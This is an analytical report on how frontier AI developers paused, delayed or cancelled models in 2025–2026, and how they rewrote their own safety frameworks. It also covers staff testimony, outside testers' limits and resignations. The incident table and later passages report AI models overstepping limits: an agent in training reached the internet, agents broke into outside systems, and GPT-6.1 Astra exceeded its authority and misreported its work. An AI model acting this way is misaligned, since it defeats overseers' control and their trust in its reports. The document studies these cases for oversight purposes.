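| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Evaluator's warning about an early version; inconclusive weapons tests | No announced delay | Stricter controls | Further training and added safeguards |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Cyber ability | About three months until the public release of a successor | General sales | Filters that pass risky queries to a weaker model |
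| OpenAI's long-running model, before July 2026 | Bad behaviour during staff use | Undisclosed | Staff lost access | New tests, training and monitoring |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Hugging Face breach and perhaps Astra's test results | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Research delays; 20% extra computing for monitored use | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber ability | 27 days from announcement to system card | Later launch; restricted cyber features | Better refusals and live monitoring |
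| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Agent in training reached the internet | 11 days | One training run abandoned | Repairs, further attacks on its own systems, no live internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeded its authority; misreported its work | Cancelled | October launch | GPT-6.2 Astra took its place in November |
| Anthropic's general releases, autumn 2026 | Misuse filters fell short | Open-ended | Some launches postponed | Better filters |
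| Anthropic's internal deployment, autumn 2026 | Unfinished testing and controls | Open-ended | Limited staff use | Stronger monitoring and controls |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run, November 2026 | Higher safety standard, no incident | At least six weeks | Part of its lead | Satisfactory progress by January |

Most of the delays whose length is known lasted weeks. The companies usually ended a delay by adding safeguards, and GPT-6.1 is the only finished model that either company gave up. Neither company has given a total cost for any of these decisions.

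### Why they stopped

A test result is the best explanation for the delay to Astra. OpenAI had a written threshold and an evaluation result that might have crossed it, and it took the step its framework required. Test results are also a good explanation for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 and for Anthropic's pause on general releases, since each company named the standard its model or filters had missed. But outsiders saw neither those standards nor the scores beforehand, so they have to trust that each company did not choose its standard after deciding to wait.

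The two-week training pause in the summer looks more like a reaction to the Hugging Face breach than to Astra's results. OpenAI's August account gives both as reasons, and the company told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, however, it wrote only that the pause came after the breach, and the dates fit that account better. OpenAI described the pause on 18 August as if it were already over, in which case it began by 4 August, at least three days before the company announced its finding about Astra. Staff may have seen worrying scores earlier, which dated test logs would confirm or rule out.

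Timing alone is weak evidence, because incidents were so frequent. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists public reports of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, or trying to, on 21 July, 30 July, 5 August, 18 September and 28 September. Of the 70 days from the first report to the last, 41 fell on the day of a report or within the following two weeks. A company that picked its pause dates at random would therefore have had a 59% chance of seeming to respond to an incident. Even if genuine responses always came within two weeks, such a coincidence would multiply the odds that the incident was the cause by only

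$$\frac{1}{0.59} \approx 1.7$$

OpenAI stopped the September run five days before telling the public about it, and it restricted its long-running model before the Hugging Face breach had brought any outside pressure. In both cases staff were reacting to what a model had done rather than to publicity.

Public pressure is harder to rule out as a reason for cancelling GPT-6.1. On the day OpenAI announced the cancellation, it also apologised for an intrusion into Australian government websites. Mother Jones reported that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without outside safety standards, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The model might have failed without this pressure too. An outside evaluator could check by running the September tests on GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. If GPT-6.2 also failed, the standard probably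 changed with the political pressure.

Staff pressure may also have played a part. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont writes that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns that delayed GPT-6.1. But researchers also run the tests, so they could simply have been reporting the results to management. Showing that pressure mattered would require comparing two models with similar scores, only one of which staff objected to.

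A share sale could lead a company to slow down to avoid an accident just before the sale, or to speed up to impress buyers. Anthropic released two models ten days before it listed its shares on 19 November, and announced the training delay eleven days after the listing. It may have wanted good news before the sale and unwelcome news after it, or it may not have decided on the delay until late November. The date of the decision would help distinguish these explanations, and the original training schedule would help show how much Anthropic gave up. If the new secure clusters could not have been ready before January anyway, it gave up very little.

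Anthropic's leaders also appear willing to wait sometimes without any of these pressures. In the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 employees, Amodei held back the first Claude because he feared setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei thought he had probably been right, but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

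The same motive could explain the delay to pretraining, although an evaluation may have contributed. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated from internal data and interviews that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that good motives can be relied on to slow development. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances.

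## How companies rewrote their own pause rules

A safety framework is meant to settle in advance what a company will do, so that nobody has to rely on its motives when a model is ready for release. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. By early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI.

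### Exceptions before the rewrite

The 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more dangerous models. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and above mostly blank because, as Anthropic (2026) later explained, it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need. The policy had one narrow exception for rivals' conduct, under which the company might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it.

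In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, which had previously required a bad actor, to cover careless competitors. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic argued that lowering its own safeguards would then add little to the overall risk. If it did so, it would have to admit publicly how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and press the US government to act.

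Anthropic also relaxed its testing schedule that month, from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. In the same update, it disclosed two small lapses. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, just before loosening the deadline, and some of the tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

Anthropic made a similar change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards. It removed sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model, from the list of attackers that this level had to stop. Its reason was that the danger at this stage came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, not from a few employees stealing the model. That is plausible, but when a company changes a rule a week before it applies, outsiders cannot tell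 whether the rule was wrong or the company was going to fail to meet it.

### Version 3.0

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop if safeguards lag behind models | The same | No general promise; delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Rivals' conduct | Exception for an extreme emergency | Exception if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Stronger safeguards only if rivals have them or Anthropic is clearly ahead |
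| Safeguards for future models | Higher levels, mostly undefined | Higher levels, mostly undefined | Recommendations to the whole industry |
| Public account | Policy and test results | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk, plus a roadmap of goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including its filters against biological and chemical weapons. It also kept the officer responsible for the policy and the channel for staff to report violations anonymously. But it gave up promises about the future. For example, it had required security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves for more capable models, and now recommends that security to everyone instead.

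In return, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced Risk Reports, published every three to six months. They cover models in internal use if these add significantly to the risk, and in them the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If the explanation depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. Anthropic also promised "a significant effort" to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

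Anthropic still promises to delay in only two narrow situations. In the first, it has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful. The two policies lead to much the same result when rivals' safeguards are known. When they aren't, Anthropic had to wait under the old policy but can proceed under the new one. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack this information, so the reversal will often matter.

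This condition also matters if other companies copy it. If two companies each promise to be careful once they have strong evidence that the other is, and both start out careless, neither will ever get that evidence. Both can keep their promises without becoming more careful.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit, and version 3.2 let the Trust ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model reached it by giving "significant help" with weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. The new test is stricter about the model's ability, which must be enough to stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, but looser about the weapon, which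 need only be about as deadly as COVID-19.

Under Anthropic's version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, at least 200 people receive the complete Risk Reports and the rest of the regular staff get a lightly redacted copy. Previously, all regular staff were to receive the complete reports. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of the material. The change still weakens a check, because staff who know what the company has cut are best placed to object.

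Companies changed their thresholds for automated AI research more often than any others. Until February, a model would cross Anthropic's lower threshold if it could do all the work of a junior researcher. On 10 February, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy. Staff had been discussing a policy of this kind since January 2025, so the result for one model is very unlikely to have caused the rewrite, although the timing looks bad.

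The threshold that remained was a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of how much that is. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together is a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means making two years' gains in one:

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

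An 81-fold gain in a year is far more than researchers would achieve just by doubling their productivity, because doubling research effort does not usually double the results.

In July Anthropic added that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. If a shortage of chips would have halved the pace and AI research tools exactly made up the difference, the threshold would not be crossed, although half the progress came from the tools. Anthropic says it wants to detect a runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace gives little sign of one. The revised threshold serves that purpose, but it is a poor measure of how much the company already depends on AI to build AI.

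### Why a costly halt discourages an honest alarm

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. RAND, a research organisation whose standards Anthropic uses, considers the highest standard "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it would require help from national security agencies.

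Williams and Freund describe another, more uncomfortable justification. If crossing a threshold triggers a costly halt, the company gains by not declaring that it has been crossed.

Suppose a company thinks there is a probability $q$ that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring this costs $D$, the price of the halt or the safeguards. If the company stays silent and the model has in fact crossed, it expects to lose $P$ through an accident or a scandal. A company that cares only about its own losses declares when

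$$q > \frac{D}{P}$$

Suppose $P$ is $2 billion. If crossing the threshold requires filters that cost $20 million, the company declares a crossing as soon as it thinks one is 1% likely. If it requires a halt that costs $1 billion, the company waits until it thinks a crossing is 50% likely. The written threshold is the same in both cases, but the company needs stronger evidence to trigger the stricter response, which is the opposite of what the people who wrote the threshold wanted.

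This can distort every step from result to action without anyone lying. Staff who measure the ability may stop looking for better ways to draw it out. Those who interpret the scores can choose a reading of "dramatic acceleration" that keeps the company running. Anyone who reports an unwelcome finding to senior managers is also telling them that hundreds of colleagues may have to stop work. The executives who decide can accept the finding but invoke an exception based on what rivals are doing. If they do pause work and the pause drags on, they can amend the policy.

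Anthropic's activation of stronger safeguards in May 2025 fits this account. It acted on inconclusive weapons tests, and it described the burden of the safeguards as reasonable. OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 fits less well, because the company said that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold even though this meant slowing development. But the Hugging Face breach had just raised the likely penalty for being caught hiding something, and the delay turned out to be short, so in the formula $P$ had gone up and $D$ was modest.

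Version 3.0 lowers $D$, and nine months later Anthropic declared a threshold crossed. In October it had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told them it had met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and the models it expected to build. This is only weak confirmation of the incentive argument, because research really had sped up and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks. Some investors may also have welcomed the news. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, accused Anthropic of privately presenting self-improving AI to investors as its competitive advantage. If he is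 right, staying silent was no longer the more profitable choice for Anthropic.

The day before the declaration, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. That judgement is compatible with the declaration, which concerned the direction of the whole company rather than a single model. Mowshowitz rejected the judgement about the model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. The estimate was for a somewhat different internal model, but he thought it was too close to a doubling for Anthropic to be confident.

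When a company weakens its pause rules, a worrying evaluation result leads to less action. Anthropic could have kept the consequences and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Outsiders who don't bear the losses from a pause have much less reason to overlook evidence that it is needed. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually judge developers' safety arguments, and METR's review of the company's August Risk Report was a step in that direction. Anthropic could redact confidential material from the review, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the July models, but this did not oblige the company to do anything.

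### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and had helped develop the original idea with METR, denies that a voluntary pause was ever the main aim. He wanted the policies to test rules that governments might later adopt, create some agreement about the risks, and push companies to build safeguards. He counts the filters against biological misuse as a success by that standard. They needed work from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts that Anthropic would have made them so robust without a written target.

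Karnofsky thinks the higher levels set targets that nobody could reach. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might cross the next thresholds within about two years, and protecting those models from state-backed hackers in that time would have meant stopping development, perhaps for years. He thinks stopping alone would have made the company look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks some developers would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the idea that they would all secretly prefer to slow down together. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. He accepts that Anthropic might someday be right to pause alone, but does not believe anyone can specify the circumstances well enough to promise a pause in advance.

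The roadmap is his replacement for the old targets, and there is a little evidence about how well it works. One goal was to build an internal system for attacking Anthropic's biological filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to find flaws. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of managing this by January 2027 and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, so this is far from an independent test, and one early finish may only mean that the goal was easy.

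### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to favour it on balance. They think that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks and has lost a way to show the world that it takes a danger seriously. But they had never thought the company was likely to pause, and the exception for rivals already made the commitment conditional. They prefer an open admission to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

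They complained that Anthropic blamed a lack of regulation but had not campaigned hard enough for regulation. In November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation that would include speed limits on AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which partly answers this complaint. They also said Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff. Anthropic has since promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

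Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepted that the company was right to admit it would not keep its commitments, but still held it responsible for having made them. People had relied on them in deciding whether to join Anthropic, support it or press for stricter laws. He quoted Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic, who said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One of those employees, Evan Hubinger, had rebuked a sceptic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear".

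Hubinger replied that he had meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, said the company had misjudged how the politics would develop, and that its new promises of transparency still matter. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, denied making a U-turn. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, conceded the most. He thinks version 3.0 is better for safety, but said that he and others had shown poor judgement by making the early commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this deserves criticism.

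Thomas's answer seems the fairest. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so amending it did not break its literal terms. But a promise that a company can rewrite constrains it only to the extent that rewriting has consequences, and here the consequence was public anger. Karnofsky treats some of that anger as a sign that people had misunderstood the policy. Mowshowitz replies that the anger was how the policy was supposed to be enforced. Mowshowitz has the better argument on that point, even if Karnofsky is right that the old targets were unworkable.

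The dispute resurfaced in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of Anthropic's failings. Amodei replied by citing costly decisions, including the delay to Mythos and very strict biological filters, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Those decisions are evidence about the company's values, but they don't make its next written promise any harder to change.

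### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company could deploy a model only if safeguards brought the risk down to medium or below, and could continue developing it only if they brought the risk down to high or below. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the scale to two thresholds. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

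The 2025 version also introduced an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This exception is tighter than Anthropic's from 2024, which applied when a rival was merely about to cross a threshold. It still depends on marginal risk, so it has the weakness that Koessler and colleagues identified.

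OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, and by November it had added safety cases and extra reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, had loosened its rules because it expected trouble keeping them.

Google DeepMind had never promised as much. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 defined "critical capability levels". In February 2025 the company added that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. It recommended these safeguards to everyone, but said its own adoption might depend on what others did. A year later Anthropic took almost the same position. Google received far less criticism, probably because it had no firmer promise to withdraw. In September 2025 Google extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

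### What the texts predict

Anthropic's policies were a poor guide to its behaviour. Its pause commitment lasted 29 months and never forced it to halt. Within a year of withdrawing the commitment, the company postponed general releases and a training run, at what Amodei called a considerable cost, while maintaining that pausing AI development altogether was "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, but it is debatable whether six weeks qualifies.

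The commitment may still have been useful. It produced better filters, and the models of 2023 and 2024 were mostly too weak to trigger it. OpenAI's framework also seems to have shaped what the company did with Astra. A framework is most informative when it names an observable trigger and a specific response, because outsiders can then check whether the company responded as promised. They cannot do this with "We would strongly consider pausing", from Anthropic's current policy, because that wording is compatible with anything the company might do.

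Comparing versions also shows which promises a company found too burdensome, and when, but not how hard staff looked for dangerous abilities or what they chose not to write down. Even the annual outside review that Anthropic commissions checks only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its judgements about risk were sound.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to cover both what companies write in their policies and how they act. Independent experts grade the companies on public evidence and answers to a questionnaire. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or slightly lower. Anthropic had the highest score, and withdrew its promise to pause less than three months later.

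## What staff and outside testers report

People close to the work can fill in some of what company policies and published test results leave out. Some have talked to researchers, some test models from outside the companies, and a few have resigned and said why.

### Interviews inside technology companies

Most technology companies took up "responsible AI", a broad label for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, in about 2018. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed people doing this work at major companies about how their organisation's structure helped or hindered them. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, described staff without formal authority, who had to rely on charm and personal influence. Their employers had principles but often ignored them when making product decisions. Staff who pushed for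 change did so largely alone and at considerable personal risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) updates this evidence with a review of 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Only two studies included controlled experiments. More than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development.

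That is about three quarters of the studies, but the share of companies may be different. A few large employers may appear repeatedly, and people who volunteer for an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. But five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, so they have little reason to exaggerate the industry's faults.

In many of the studies, product teams set the schedule and the budget, and the staff who test for bias or privacy problems have to work within them. Some staff said they had time only for superficial tests. Others met resistance from senior managers when their work would cost money or delay a launch. These problems were worse at startups than at large companies. If the launch date is fixed before testing starts, staff who find a problem have to persuade others to delay the launch before anyone will fix it.

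Success usually means shipping a product that performs well, and people plan their careers accordingly. Practitioners in several studies said that colleagues avoided responsible AI because other work had more resources. Those who continued working on it worried that it was becoming box-ticking. To get more support, they cited regulation, the company's reputation, or customer demand. Many added that appeals to profit tended to produce only superficial compliance.

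Few practitioners knew the standard software for testing fairness before 2022, but many have used it since 2023. Some companies now require products to meet risk thresholds before deployment. Practitioners seem to have gained testing tools faster than they have gained the time and authority to act on the results.

Support from the top appears to help. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) combines a survey of product managers with interviews. When leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that a manager took any given precaution were between 1.94 and 4.42 times as high as when the company offered no such support. These are ratios of odds, so the change in probability is smaller than it sounds. Take a precaution that 20% of unsupported managers would adopt, which is odds of 0.25. At the top of the range, the share rises to

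$$\frac{4.42 \times 0.25}{1 + 4.42 \times 0.25} \approx 52\%$$

and at the bottom to about 33%. Careful managers may also choose to work for committed leaders, in which case the leaders deserve less of the credit. And the precautions included things like training courses, which are much cheaper than postponing a launch.

Resistance can come from practitioners as well as executives. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes research inside one technology organisation during part of 2023, when researchers sat in on eleven meetings and four working sessions. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but found that practitioners' reluctance to engage with them was the bigger problem. This was only one organisation, but the finding is a reason not to assume that every engineer is cautious and every executive reckless.

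Much of this research concerns ordinary products rather than catastrophic risks at frontier developers, which have specialised safety teams and written thresholds. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, is running an anonymous survey with Coventry University on what stops staff at six frontier developers from speaking up. Its results would be much more relevant to the decisions this report covers, although the respondents will again be volunteers.

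### What objecting costs

People who take a complaint outside their organisation often suffer for it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that whistleblowing damaged the person's career prospects in 43–57% of cases, and that four of the thirty people received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40–80% of cases.

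These figures cover only people who spoke up. The study could not include anyone who stayed quiet out of fear, or the many people who presumably raised a concern with their manager and got it fixed. It is therefore a poor guide to the risk of an ordinary objection, but it does show why someone might hesitate to make a public one.

In the best-known recent case at OpenAI, the company fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of erotica on ChatGPT, according to a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report summarised in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who knew only that she had objected and then lost her job may have become more careful about objecting.

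Money has also kept people quiet. From 2019 or earlier until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise it in order to keep shares they had already earned, which were often most of their pay. The practice became public only because Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement. We can therefore infer very little from the silence of people who left in those years.

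*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework 25% for its speak-up culture, because the framework guaranteed neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. The next month, OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy on raising concerns, which OpenAI says protects employees' right to raise safety issues. Both the score and the policy concern written commitments, and staff will probably judge the policy by what happens to the first few people who use it.

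### Days instead of weeks

Outside testers struggle instead to get enough time with the model. In July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, some said they were getting far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* adds that testers often share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap that they hit before finishing a thorough evaluation.

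The lost time could matter a great deal. Suppose a tester has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw on any working day. Over three weeks, or 15 working days, the chance of finding it is

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$$

and over three days it is only 14%. The loss is smaller if testers find most of the serious flaws early on, and larger if they need the first few days to build their tools. In either case, a clean report after three days is much weaker evidence of safety than one after three weeks.

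Tests are also becoming more expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, has been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, based on unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. One frontier developer dismissed the concern, telling him its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead.

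Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thinks deadlines are short and access is limited because developers let testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". This could also soften what testers publish, since one who embarrasses a developer may not get access to the next model. METR has kept its access after publicly disagreeing with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed a threshold, but most of the testers who complained about deadlines did so anonymously. Nobody has counted how often deadlines have shrunk.

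Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks testing just before a public release is too late anyway, because a misaligned model can already do harm during training. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which would help with both late testing and the deadlines but would not give evaluators a veto. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

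More authority would not have prevented every failure, because in one case nobody recognised the warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues also recount the UN scientific panel's finding that OpenAI engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, two months before the company understood what it meant.

### The resignations of 2026

Some staff have left frontier developers over safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's research on safeguards, left in February 2026. In his letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let the company's values govern its actions.

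Jacob Coxon's resignation had a much larger effect than either of these. Coxon, 27, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts had 169 million views within a week, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried that a company in a race would eventually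 have to cut corners, and that staff sometimes used an excessive fear of OpenAI or China to justify pushing ahead. His account is evidence of the pressure on Anthropic, but it does not show that the company ignored any particular warning.

Coxon's former colleagues mostly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and that more senior employees are more concerned. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed;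 they saw the danger in roughly the same way but disagreed about what to do.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI about a month later, and his objections were more directly about how the company releases its systems. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. He objected to "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a system, watches for problems and then strengthens its safeguards. This approach accepts some failures in order to learn from them, and he expects the failures to become more serious as models improve. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next". He wants companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields, and to develop the science needed to trust a model's choices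 before they build much more capable models.

OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had just done both, pausing training in September and cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Robinson could answer that OpenAI paused training only after an agent had reached the internet, which is the pattern he was criticising. The cancellation supports OpenAI's claim better, because the company found the model's faults before any customer did.

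### How far to believe them

People who resign in public are unlikely to be typical of AI researchers. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), *What are AI researchers worried about?*, only 3% named existential risk when asked what worried them most. The share was similar in industry and universities, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. More researchers mentioned the control of advanced AI, and many more mentioned how people use AI outside the laboratory.

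This contradicts Coxon less than it seems to. Someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which they may regard as certain. When a 2022 survey asked machine-learning researchers directly about outcomes as bad as extinction, the typical answer was 5%. Most AI researchers also don't work on frontier models. But the new survey is a good reason not to treat Coxon, Hubinger and Marks as typical of the field.

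Employees who stay have their own reasons to be less than truthful. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Anthropic's listing made many of its employees millionaires and some of them billionaires. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak out, although he still holds shares in OpenAI. Hubinger and Marks made their statements while their employer was preparing to sell shares to the public.

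The accounts of people who stayed are the most convincing evidence that staff at Anthropic take the danger seriously and feel unable to stop. Saying "our model is frighteningly capable" may be good advertising because it makes the product sound powerful, but "we have no plan to control it" works much less well, especially with investors before a listing. The accounts are weaker evidence about how often managers overrule a specific test result, which hardly any of these people discussed in public.

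### Whether cautious staff should stay

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He also concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than anyone outside. His nonprofit, LawZero, is recruiting and has more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, so he has a stake in whether staff leave, though not an improper one.

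A common argument for staying is that if careful people leave, less careful people will take their jobs. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says many of his former colleagues feel trapped by this. The argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who stays adds only the difference between her work and her replacement's. Suppose a careful tester has a 10% chance each year of catching a dangerous fault that everyone else would miss, and her replacement would have a 7% chance. By staying, she adds three percentage points. Similarly, if a pretraining researcher leaves and the company hires someone almost as good, the company barely slows down.

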